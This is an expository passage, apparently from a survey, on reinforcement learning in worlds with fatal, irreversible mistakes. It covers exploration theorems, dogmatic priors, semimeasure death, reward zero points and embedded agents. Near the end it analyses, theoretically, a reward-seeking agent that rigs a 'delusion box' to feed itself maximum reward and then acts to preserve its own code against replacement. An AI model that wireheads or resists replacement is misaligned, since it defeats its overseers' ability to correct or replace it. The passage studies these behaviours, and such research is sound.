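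Bootstrapping over such a long run can make the value estimates unstable, so the training code still relies on artificial endings. At every hundredth step, it drops $V(s')$ from the target as if the episode had ended, while the agent carries on. This deliberately repeats the error of treating a time limit as a death, to make learning more stable. Sharma and colleagues had already used the same method. It largely solved the problem for a simulated cheetah but not for a simulated fish, which had to undo its task before it could practise again.

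The skills needed for repeated practice do not automatically carry over to a single attempt. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced MEDAL, a method that substantially reduced the extra experience an agent needs to learn EARL's door-closing task without frequent resets. When Chen and colleagues tested MEDAL on the single-life mug task, it succeeded in three of ten runs.

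*Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey, 2023) gives a theoretical guarantee for learning in a single run. Many methods explore by making the agent's actions more random, but random actions may still produce similar experiences, for instance if a two-legged robot keeps falling over. Maximum diffusion learning instead favours policies that make the sequence of *states* as varied as the robot's body and the laws of motion allow.

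Berrueta and colleagues show that the ideal agent of this kind moves through its states like a diffusing particle. Its path is ergodic, which means that one long run eventually has the same statistics as many separate runs. The agent can therefore gather in one continuous run the varied data that other learners get from many episodes. Berrueta and colleagues use this to prove that such agents can learn in a single run however they are initialised. In a toy task, they made it steadily harder for a point to move sideways, and their method still succeeded after two established methods had failed.

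The guarantee holds only if the ergodicity assumption does. A robot that can break violates this assumption, because its single run stops producing data when it breaks, while other robots continue. An agent that spreads its visits over every state it can reach will also eventually enter a fatal one.

Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot*, tested maximum diffusion learning on a physical robot. Six soft actuators tilted a platform to balance a sliding puck, and the robot learned in one run without resets or earlier data. Walls kept the puck from falling off, but it could still get stuck in a corner, where the robot could learn almost nothing. Avtges and colleagues reduced this risk by starting with easy targets near the centre.

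The researchers also cut through half of the actuators with bolt cutters, and the robot still learned to balance almost as well as before. This damage was irreversible, but they inflicted it themselves, so the robot did not have to predict it, and the learning program survived.

Recent work on continual learning sets stricter conditions. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ask for one uninterrupted lifetime, with no reset that restores an earlier state or erases the consequences of an action. They object to resets partly because a reset can rescue an agent from a bad situation. Their condition allows irreversible failure but doesn't require it, since a world where used-up resources stay used up would also satisfy it. REVERSAL-BENCH (2026) addresses irreversible failure directly.

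By this standard, Meinert and colleagues find that *Leave no Trace* falls short because it still relies on repeated attempts. They rate LiSP more highly. LiSP, a planning method by Lu and colleagues, uses a learned model to avoid states from which it is unlikely to recover. In tests on Hopper and Ant, it runs without resets while the required speed changes. It assumes an initial dataset and a known reward function, so some of its knowledge comes from outside the lifetime.

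### What a real test would need

In the experiments with *Leave no Trace*, EARL, QWALE and the soft robot, the learner survives even its worst mistake. A destroyed learner learns nothing more, so a learner has to predict its own destruction without ever having experienced it. How well a particular design can do this is an open question.

A test would need states that end the learner itself. When an agent enters one, the experimenters would have to delete its memory and learned parameters and make sure no later agent learns from the run. They would also have to discard the final step and its terminal flag, since an agent that updated on them would be learning from its own death.

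Experimenters can also leak information to the agent. Meinert and colleagues warn that tuning a program's settings over complete lifetimes can give it information that an agent with only one life could not have. If researchers keep the settings under which fewer agents died, later agents benefit from those deaths. To prevent this, researchers would need to fix the settings in advance or tune them in worlds with different dangers. They would also need to check any pretraining data, because recorded deaths with a terminal flag would already give the agent much of the information it is supposed to predict.

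The world would also need to contain indirect evidence of danger, such as warning signs or the wreckage of other robots, in amounts the experimenters can vary. If agents die less often as the evidence increases, their earlier deaths were at least partly due to ignorance. If agents of one design keep dying however much evidence they get, while agents of another design learn from it, the first design probably has a biased prior or generalises poorly. A matching world in which agents can escape the states that were fatal in the first would show how much of the loss comes from irreversibility and how much from the difficulty of the task.

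Ten runs per condition would be too few. If all ten agents survived, the true death rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, about 300 agents would all have to survive the test. A simulator makes this practical because the experimenters can restart the world for each new agent without passing on anything from the previous one.

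## Exploration in worlds with fatal mistakes

An agent must try new actions to find better ones, but some of those actions may be fatal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved, roughly, that an agent that explores enough to learn to act well in every possible world will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so.

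### Asymptotic optimality

The theorem concerns agents that meet a standard called asymptotic optimality. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined a strong and a weak version. Both compare the value of the agent's policy, $V^\pi$, with the value of the best policy available from that point on, $V^*$. Values are rescaled so that 0 means no reward ever again and 1 means the maximum reward forever.

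A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of a given class, the gap between the two values shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the history $h_t$ grows:

$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap shrinks to zero:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^*_\mu(h_k) - V^\pi_\mu(h_k)\right] \to 0$$

Suppose an agent's gap is 0.5 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number, and zero otherwise. The agent keeps making serious mistakes forever, so it fails the strong standard. But it makes only 100 of them in the first 10,000 steps, for an average gap of 0.005. The average tends toward zero as the steps continue, so the agent meets the weak standard.

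Both standards measure the agent against the best it can do from where it is now. If a robot falls down a shaft where no policy can earn more than 0.1, and it earns 0.1, its gap is zero, even though it might have earned 0.9 by staying out. For a dead agent, every policy is worth 0, so its gap is also zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent would count as optimal even if it deliberately entered a "hell" it could not leave. They suspect that this is unavoidable for any learner in a world with permanent mistakes.

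Whether any agent can meet the strong standard depends on whether it may act at random. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy can meet it in the class of all deterministic computable environments, under any computable discounting of later rewards, but Leike stresses that this holds only for deterministic policies. A policy that randomises can explore infinitely often and still approach the optimal value, provided its probability of exploring falls towards zero. This is possible because the value is an expectation taken before the agent knows whether it will explore. Cohen and colleagues cite one such agent, Inq, which is strongly optimal under geometric discounting.

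### Why the agent must try everything

The theorem assumes that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. The agent may still receive the maximum reward now and then, even infinitely often, but not almost all the time. An agent that was already receiving nearly the maximum forever would have nothing to gain from exploring and could stop exploring.

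The theorem also needs a precise sense in which an event remains possible. An event $E$ is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a situation that recurs forever and that a program can recognise from the history,
- a computable plan,
- a number of steps $k$, and
- a probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

such that following the plan for $k$ steps from that situation would make $E$ happen with probability at least $\varepsilon$ every time. For example, a robot's rounds might bring it back to the edge of a shaft forever. If walking forward three steps from the edge always has at least a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the robot, its destruction is accessible infinitely often. An event that does not meet this definition "becomes inaccessible".

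The theorem states that if No Heaven holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then for any event $E$, with probability 1, $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible.

The main step of the proof is a lemma that such an agent tries everything. In the simplest case, a single step forward takes the robot over the edge. Suppose the robot takes this step only five times in its whole existence. A second world could be identical to the true one until the sixth such step, after which every reward is the maximum. This second world is computable if the first is, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it.

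The robot never takes the sixth step, so it behaves the same way and has the same experiences in both worlds. In the second world, however, it is one step from heaven whenever it stands at the edge, so the best available value there is 1. Its own value stays below 1 by some margin because of No Heaven. This gap recurs at every visit to the edge and never shrinks to zero, which contradicts the guarantee. The robot must therefore take the sixth step and, by the same reasoning, every later one. For a longer plan, the proof adds one action at a time, since an agent that carries out the first two steps infinitely often is infinitely often one step from completing the third.

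Each time the agent carries out the dangerous plan, it survives with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, so it survives $n$ separate attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, and the agent never stops trying, so the probability that it survives forever is zero.

One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and did not try, but it bothered him that he could never be sure and might always be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing such possibilities, because the next attempt might turn out differently. It could stop only if prior knowledge ruled out worlds in which the next jump leads to heaven, and the theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance.

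Cohen and colleagues also ran approximate versions of Inq and two other exploring agents, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, in a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The three agents explored until they fell into traps, while a fourth agent, which left exploration to a mentor, did better. The programs planned only six steps ahead and the averages cover 20 runs, so the experiment illustrates the theorem on a small scale but adds little independent support for it.

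No practical program has a guarantee that covers every computable world, but practical programs can still have the same problem. A common way to explore is to take a random action on, say, 10% of steps. With four possible actions, the probability of any particular three-step sequence is then at least $0.025^3$, or one in 64,000, each time the program has the chance to carry it out, so a program that returns to the shaft forever will eventually walk over the edge.

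### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event that the agent is destroyed, and deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that percepts no longer depend on actions. Both definitions have odd cases. For instance, an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine, and on some views of personal identity it would survive the loss of the original. The theorem holds for any event, so readers can use whichever definition they prefer.

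Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They argue that capable agents in the real world can normally destroy themselves, which is why mental hospitals take pens away from some patients. In their view, an agent that cannot destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act. They accept that "incapacitated" doesn't suit a chess program, which never could destroy itself.

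The word also fits poorly in other cases. Suppose that engineers make the shaft safer after every fall, so that the successive risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. No fixed $\varepsilon$ is below all these risks, so if the shaft is the only danger, destruction counts as inaccessible, although every fall could still be fatal. As in the earlier example with these risks, a robot that goes on falling has a 50% chance of surviving forever, and it has lost none of its abilities. The theorem establishes that a surviving agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with at least some fixed probability. It is plausible that this amounts to incapacity in the real world, but that is a further claim.

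The theorem also puts no upper bound on when the fatal attempt happens. It describes an infinite run, and an agent whose exploration becomes rare enough could work for a very long time first.

For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. The event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, where regular access means that the dangerous situation recurs in a positive fraction of all steps, not just infinitely often. If the robot comes to the shaft on every tenth step forever, this conclusion applies. If it comes only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the fraction of steps spent there shrinks to zero, and a weakly optimal agent may always refuse to jump, because any reward it misses at such rare moments hardly affects its average gap.

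### What changes when mistakes are reversible

Regret is a stricter measure than asymptotic optimality because it compares the agent with the best policy from the start of the run, so falling into a trap counts against the agent. Leike follows the usual convention of calling a class of problems learnable if some algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps in every problem in the class. The class of all computable environments is not learnable in this sense, because it contains both worlds of Hutter's HeavenHell problem, and no agent can do well in both.

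The guarantee returns in environments that allow recovery. Leike calls an environment recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\!\left[V^*(h_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\!\left[V^*(h_t)\right]\right| \to 0$$

The first term is the expected future value at step $t$ for an agent that has acted optimally so far. The second is the expected future value for an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$ until step $t$ and acts optimally from then on. In a recoverable environment, the difference shrinks to zero even for the worst $\pi$, so past mistakes matter less and less.

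Leike proves that in such an environment, an agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning its *expected* gap shrinks to zero. Thompson sampling has this property. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the probabilities it currently assigns, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again.

The theorem also restricts how the agent discounts the future. Every step must have positive weight, and the weights must never increase. The agent's effective horizon, or how far ahead it looks, must grow more slowly than the time elapsed. Geometric discounting meets these conditions, but it makes recoverability hard to satisfy.

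To see why, suppose that climbing out of a ditch takes 100 steps without reward, while life outside gives a reward of 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent loses 63% of the value ahead during the climb, whether it starts at step 100 or step 100 million. An alternative discount in Leike gives step $t$ the weight $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, which makes the agent look further ahead as it ages. During the same climb, it then loses about 39% of the remaining value at step 10,000, 5% at step one million and 0.5% at step 100 million. Recovery therefore requires both a way out and a discount that gives enough weight to rewards after the climb.

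A fatal mistake that the best policy would have avoided violates recoverability under any discounting, since a dead agent's future value is zero. Inevitable death satisfies the definition. If every policy carries at least a 1% risk of death per step, agents that acted well and badly will all eventually die, and the difference between them vanishes. No policy can expect more than 100 units of reward in total, so regret cannot keep growing with the length of the run. The guarantee holds but is of little use, because it allows an agent to die on its first step when it could have expected to live for about a hundred.

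### How a Bayesian agent avoids the theorem

AIXI and other agents that maximise expected reward under a prior are not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Leike credits this result to Laurent Orseau, who called the reason the "good enough effect". At some point the agent expects to lose more reward by exploring further than it would gain. Such an agent doesn't have to try everything, so the theorem does not apply to it.

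Cohen and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand. An agent has two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns prior probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the second button's reward is always 0, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ Its discount factor is 0.9.

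At step 0, the probability that the second button already pays is 1/4. Trying it once, and going back to the first button if it fails, is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying. The agent should therefore explore. Now suppose that it tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the button never pays rises to 102/103. Even if the agent generously assumes that the button has begun to pay in all the remaining cases, another attempt is worth at most

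$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent never presses the second button again. If that button begins to pay at step 5,000, the agent goes on collecting half of what it could have had.

Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring. But a Bayesian agent may still make a fatal attempt early on, like the agent that gave the untried lever a 40% chance of being fatal and pulled it at once. What it explores and when it stops depend on its prior and on percepts that may never include evidence about the danger. The Bayesian agent has given up a guarantee that holds in every world, which would have protected it from a bad prior.

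### A prior that makes AIXI too afraid

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad prior can make AIXI follow any given computable policy because it expects deviating to be worse. They call this a dogmatic prior.

The construction starts with an ordinary Solomonoff-style mixture $\xi$ and a policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing". It adds a hypothesis $\nu$ that makes the same predictions as $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. As soon as the agent does anything else, $\nu$ predicts a reward of 0 forever. The new prior combines the two:

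$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent assigns about 99% probability to $\nu$ and 1% to $\xi$. Deviating from $\pi$ has an expected value of at most about 0.0099, because it yields no reward if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 if $\xi$ is. Following $\pi$ has whatever expected value $\xi$ predicts, say 0.3. AIXI therefore keeps following $\pi$ unless $\pi$'s expected value falls to about 0.01.

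Evidence cannot remove this fear while the agent obeys, because both hypotheses assign the same probability to everything it sees, so their relative weights never change. Watching other agents break the rule without harm would not help either, since under $\nu$ only this agent would be harmed. For the same reason, observation cannot correct the robot with the opposite belief, that the hydraulic press would not harm it.

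When AIXI has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, a dogmatic prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third digit right, although random guessing would get about half right. Such a prior can hold the agent to any computable policy by making it expect hell if it deviates. That includes a policy that will in fact walk the robot into the press, as long as the policy's expected reward under $\xi$ isn't already very low.

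A dogmatic prior still gives every computable environment some weight, as a Solomonoff-style prior should. It in effect measures program length in an unusual language. Requiring that short programs can translate between that language and an ordinary one would not reliably exclude the prior, because with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the translator in one direction needs only 7 bits, and the length of the other depends mainly on how complicated $\pi$ is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* classes such languages as unnatural but finds no satisfactory general test of which languages are natural.

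An agent that knows no mistake is permanent can overcome this fear if it looks far enough ahead. The class of ergodic environments with finitely many states contains no hell, and in this class Bayes-optimal agents are strongly asymptotically optimal if their effective horizon grows without limit. Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent if the horizon stays bounded, presumably because a long enough detour is as bad as hell to an agent that doesn't look beyond it.

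### Ergodicity in economics

The physicist Ole Peters has built a research programme, ergodicity economics, on a different sense of "ergodic". In this sense, a quantity is ergodic if its average over many people at one moment equals its average for one person over a long time. Baumann and colleagues apply a similar sense to rewards.

In a standard example, a player starts with $100 and stakes all their money on a coin toss each round. Heads increases the money by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. The average over many players grows by 5% per round, since $0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.05$, and reaches about $13,150 after 100 rounds.

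A typical player, though, gets about as many heads as tails. One of each multiplies the money by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so 50 of each leave

$$100 \times 0.9^{50} \approx 0.52,$$

or 52 cents. Only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with, and a few enormous winners account for most of the average. The gamble is therefore not ergodic in Peters's sense.

The player's world may still be ergodic in the sense used in reinforcement learning. If the player can stop gambling at any time and earn or spend money one cent at a time, some policy leads from any balance to any other, so no loss is permanent. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is about permanent losses, so the gap between the two averages does not imply it.

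The remedies differ too. A player who knows the odds can avoid ruin by betting less. Staking a quarter of the money each round multiplies it by 1.125 after heads and 0.9 after tails, which leaves a typical player with about $186 after 100 rounds. The robot at the edge of the shaft can't do the same, because it doesn't know the risk and can't expose only part of itself to a fall.

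## Writing death into a formal model of the future

A Bayesian agent plans by assigning a probability to each possible next percept. If the agent might die, its model must also cover the case in which no percept arrives. A modeller can leave some probability unassigned for this case, or add a special percept that stands for death. AIXI's mixture of hypotheses already leaves some probability unassigned, for reasons originally unrelated to death.

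### Probabilities that add up to 0.9

Suppose the delivery robot is about to turn a corner. It expects an open corridor with probability 0.5, a crowd with probability 0.3 and a locked door with probability 0.1, and it gives no other percept any probability. The three numbers add up to 0.9, and theorists call the shortfall of 0.1 the semimeasure loss. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the loss is

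$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e}\nu(e \mid h,a),$$

where the sum runs over all possible next percepts $e$. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that allows such shortfalls. If the loss is zero after every history, the semimeasure is an ordinary probability measure.

AIXI's mixture has gaps because its hypotheses are programs, and some programs stop producing output. Suppose four programs fit everything the robot has seen so far. Three of them, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, go on to output the three percepts. The fourth, with weight 0.1, outputs nothing more because it halts or gets stuck in an endless loop. The probabilities the robot assigns to the three percepts therefore add up to 0.9.

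Such programs can't be reliably removed from the mixture, because nobody can reliably identify them. A program that has run for an hour without output might produce a percept in the next second, or never. Telling which is a version of the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examine a version of Solomonoff's prior that counts only programs with endless output. For some choices of universal Turing machine, its predictions are not even limit computable, while the ordinary prior's predictions, including the gaps, are limit computable.

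A simpler remedy, Solomonoff normalisation, divides each probability by the sum of all the probabilities. The robot's probabilities become about 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. This closes the gap by assuming that a percept always arrives. If the gap represents a 10% chance of death, normalising removes that chance from the model.

### Two descriptions of the same death

Martin and colleagues leave the gap in place and interpret it as the agent's estimate of its probability of dying at that step. Under this definition, which they call semimeasure-death, the robot at the corner has a 10% chance of dying. They point out that the definition can express any pattern of risk, because for every sequence of death probabilities there are infinitely many semimeasures whose gaps equal those probabilities.

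Their other definition uses a state that returns a special "death percept" forever. To convert the first definition into this one, they keep the probabilities of ordinary percepts and give the missing probability to the death percept. The robot now has four possible percepts, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* completes semimeasures in the same way, using an extra symbol that repeats forever once it appears.

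If the death percept carries a reward of 0, every policy has the same value under both descriptions. The proof writes the value under the death-state description as a sum over future steps and splits the possible histories at each step into two groups:

$$V' = \sum_{k}\gamma^k\left(\sum_{\text{alive at }k} P(h)\,r_k + \sum_{\text{dead at }k} P(h)\cdot 0\right)$$

If the agent is alive at step $k$, it has received only ordinary percepts, so the history has the same probability and the same reward under both descriptions. If the agent is dead at step $k$, the reward is 0 and the term disappears. The remaining terms sum to the value under the description with gaps. This is true of every policy, so the best policy is the same under both descriptions.

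Suppose the three ordinary percepts at the corner carry rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The expected reward at that step is $0.5 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.67$, whether the remaining 0.1 of probability is missing or assigned to a percept with zero reward.

Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. The theorem supports this for planning, since an agent with the right gaps chooses as well as one with an explicit death state, but it does not show that an agent's gaps will be right. Engineers inspecting such an agent might also find nothing in its model that they could recognise as death.

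The proof uses a formula for value that counts every reward the agent receives before it dies. An older formula for AIXI with an unlimited future counts only rewards in histories that never end, so it "conditions on surviving forever", as Leike and Hutter put it. They illustrate the difference with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward, and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that maximises expected reward should take the first action, but the older formula values that action at 0, so an agent using it takes the second.

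Under the older formula, the delivery robot's direct route through the crowd would be worth nothing at any discount factor, because no robot survives a 1% risk per trip forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot would therefore choose a route worth 800 points over one worth 817. Leike and Hutter replaced the formula mainly because the newer one is easier to approximate. They decline to say whether it is reasonable to think that an environment might end.

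### Why the zero point of reward matters

If death has a value of 0, it is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues prove that with non-negative rewards, AIμ, the agent that knows its true environment, never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death as long as some other action has a value above 0. They also prove that with negative rewards, it always takes such a fatal action if one is available.

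An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ has two levers. The safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, so pulling it forever is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. The fatal lever kills the agent at once and is worth 0, so the agent pulls the safe lever. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the safe lever gives −0.5 per step and pulling it forever is worth −5. The fatal lever is still worth 0, so the agent now pulls that one.

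Such a shift would change nothing if the agent could not die. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward would add $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy, and the ranking would stay the same. An agent that can die collects the extra $c$ only while it lives:

$$V_c = V + c\sum_{k}\gamma^k S_k$$

Here $S_k$ is the probability that the agent is still alive to receive the reward $k$ steps ahead. A positive $c$ therefore rewards the agent for each step it survives, and a negative $c$ penalizes it. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number has no such effect, because it leaves 0 unchanged.

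The shift can change the agent's behaviour well before any reward becomes negative. Add a third lever that pays 0.8, but kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each pull, before it pays. Pulling this lever forever is worth

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 3.79.$$

The table shows the value of each lever after different shifts.

| Added to every reward | Safe lever | Risky lever | Fatal lever | Best choice |
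|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.79 | 0 | Safe |
| −0.3 | 2.00 | 2.37 | 0 | Risky |
| −1 | −5.00 | −0.95 | 0 | Fatal |

After a shift of −0.3, both levers that give any reward still give a positive one, so the agent avoids certain death, as the theorem guarantees. But it now accepts a 10% risk of death at every pull, which it would have refused before the shift. Its choice changes at a shift of about −0.23.

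The walking robot that came to prefer falling over has the same problem, because its terminal flag also fixes the value of death at 0. A designer can avoid this by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others. If the reward in that state is −1 per step forever, the fatal lever is worth −10 after the last shift in the table, and the agent goes back to the safe lever.

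Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reversal as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, and nobody would have to specify the trigger in advance. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard. Their theorem also covers only an agent that knows which actions are fatal. AIXI would act on its own estimate of the loss, so if it wrongly believed that an off switch was harmless, negative rewards alone would give it no reason to press the switch.

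### Reading the gap as ignorance

A program that stops producing output may describe a world in which the agent's percepts end, or it may be a predictor that has failed. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that interpreting the resulting loss of probability as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as interpreting it as a chance of death.

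An agent that is ignorant in this sense has a credal set rather than a single probability for each percept. The set contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least the probability the semimeasure gives it. At the corner, the missing 0.1 could be divided among the three percepts in any way, so the probability of an open corridor is between 0.5 and 0.6, that of a crowd between 0.3 and 0.4, and that of a locked door between 0.1 and 0.2.

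To compare actions, the agent still needs a single number for each. The Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability, gives the lowest expected value under any distribution in the credal set. The robot's expected reward at that step is lowest when the missing 0.1 is assigned to the locked door, which has the smallest reward. This gives $0.67 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.69$, compared with 0.67 if the missing 0.1 means death and about 0.74 if the robot normalises.

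These differences between death and pessimistic ignorance disappear when the lowest possible reward is 0. The worst that can follow a gap is then a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals the standard value in this case.

When 0 is not a possible reward, the two readings can recommend different actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the payment arrives. A reward at step $t$ counts $2^{-t}$ times its face value. If the gap means death, always taking action 1 is worth

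$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 1 = 1,$$

and always taking action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \frac{2}{3},$$

because the agent survives to collect the payment at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. The agent should take action 1.

If the gap means ignorance, the worst case after it is a reward of 1 at every later step, since this environment has no lower reward. An agent that always takes action 2 therefore gets at least 1 per step, which is worth 1 in total after discounting. At step $t$ it also has a probability of at least $2^{-t}$ of receiving an extra 1, which adds $\sum 4^{-t} = 1/3$. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral for action 2 exceeds 2/3. Its value of 4/3 also exceeds the value of action 1, so the agent should take action 2. If the gap instead means death, the agent dies after two pulls on average.

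The ignorance reading removes the dependence on the zero point of reward. Adding a constant to every reward also shifts the value of the worst possible continuation, so the Choquet integral of every policy moves by the same amount. Suppose rewards in the lever example can be anything from 0 to 1, and a designer subtracts 1 from all of them. The worst continuation after the fatal lever is then −1 per step forever, worth −10, and the agent still prefers the safe lever. The drawback is that the agent treats death as no worse than the worst life available to it, and in the perilous environment even the worst life is good.

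The choice of reading also affects what a designer has to specify. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to goals other than collecting reward by assigning a utility to each possible history. If gaps mean ignorance, the designer only has to assign utilities to endless histories, but if gaps mean death, the designer must also assign them to histories that end early, such as one in which a robot completes an important delivery and is then destroyed. Wyeth and Hutter also find that the Choquet integral can be easier to compute. They do not claim that ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst, and they suggest that a better-justified way of normalising might be preferable to both readings.

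They write that they are "not aware of strong arguments" that the gap tends to coincide with a chance of death. For the robot at the corner, the gap of 0.1 is the weight of a program that stops producing output, and the program might stop because of an endless loop in its arithmetic that has nothing to do with what is behind the corner. The gap would be a good estimate of danger only if programs with substantial weight tended to stop where the robot would really be destroyed.

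### Environments that can rewrite the agent

An agent can also be destroyed while its percepts continue, if something overwrites its program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as assuming that its policy is fixed, whatever happens in the environment. AIXI can represent an end to its percepts as a gap. But when it plans for a future in which percepts continue, it assumes that it will still be choosing the actions.

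Ring and Orseau drop this assumption in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). In their model, the agent's code is part of the environment. At each step, the environment returns an observation and the program that will choose the next action. A computer outside the environment, which they assume to be infinitely fast, runs that program. The environment can therefore replace or delete the agent. When the agent evaluates a possible future, it accounts for this by working out what the returned program would do there, even if that program is no longer its own.

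Ring and Orseau use this model to compare several agents. Their survival agent receives a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original, and 0 otherwise. Their reinforcement learning agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but it also has access to a "delusion box", a device that can alter its observations, including its reward, before they reach it. The agent can set the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. If it would expect an average reward $\bar r$ without the box, it starts using the box at the latest when it believes in the box's existence with probability above

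$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r},$$

which is two thirds for $\bar r = 0.5$.

The agent can now get the maximum reward forever, unless something changes its code. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which only one other program can replace it, a "simpleton" that always sets the box to deliver 0. The reward is 1 as long as the original program is in place and acts optimally, and 0 once the simpleton takes over. The reward therefore equals 1 at exactly the steps where the survival agent's utility does, so the same policy is best for both agents. An agent built to collect reward would behave as if its only aim were to preserve its code.

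The argument covers agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to behave similarly in the long run, but they present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" because they lack rigorous proofs. The result also depends on where the zero point lies, as in Martin and colleagues' theorems. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the reinforcement learning agent would have no reason to resist being replaced, while the survival agent would still have one.

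Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose goal is to make observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It avoids the delusion box because a box it programmed itself cannot teach it much about the outside world. It also protects its code, but only because it must remain intelligent to keep learning. Survival alone does not satisfy its goal, so it does not come to resemble the survival agent.

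An agent that strongly values survival can still have inaccurate beliefs about danger. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Because the deletion is temporary, the agent can learn from it, and eventually stops taking that action for good. If the environment later stopped deleting the program, the agent would never find out.

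In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring go further and remove the outside computer. The environment itself computes the agent, which is subject to the environment's limits on time and space. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture all the problems of being part of one's environment, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

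A model that can represent death may still assign it the wrong probability. One semimeasure might assign a loss of 0.99 to the hydraulic press and 0 to a doorway, while another might reverse these values. The equivalence theorem holds for both, so it cannot replace a sound prior. A robot that assigns the press a loss of one in a million can represent its own death, but it will still climb into the press for a small reward.

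## Whether a learner outside its own world model can predict its destruction

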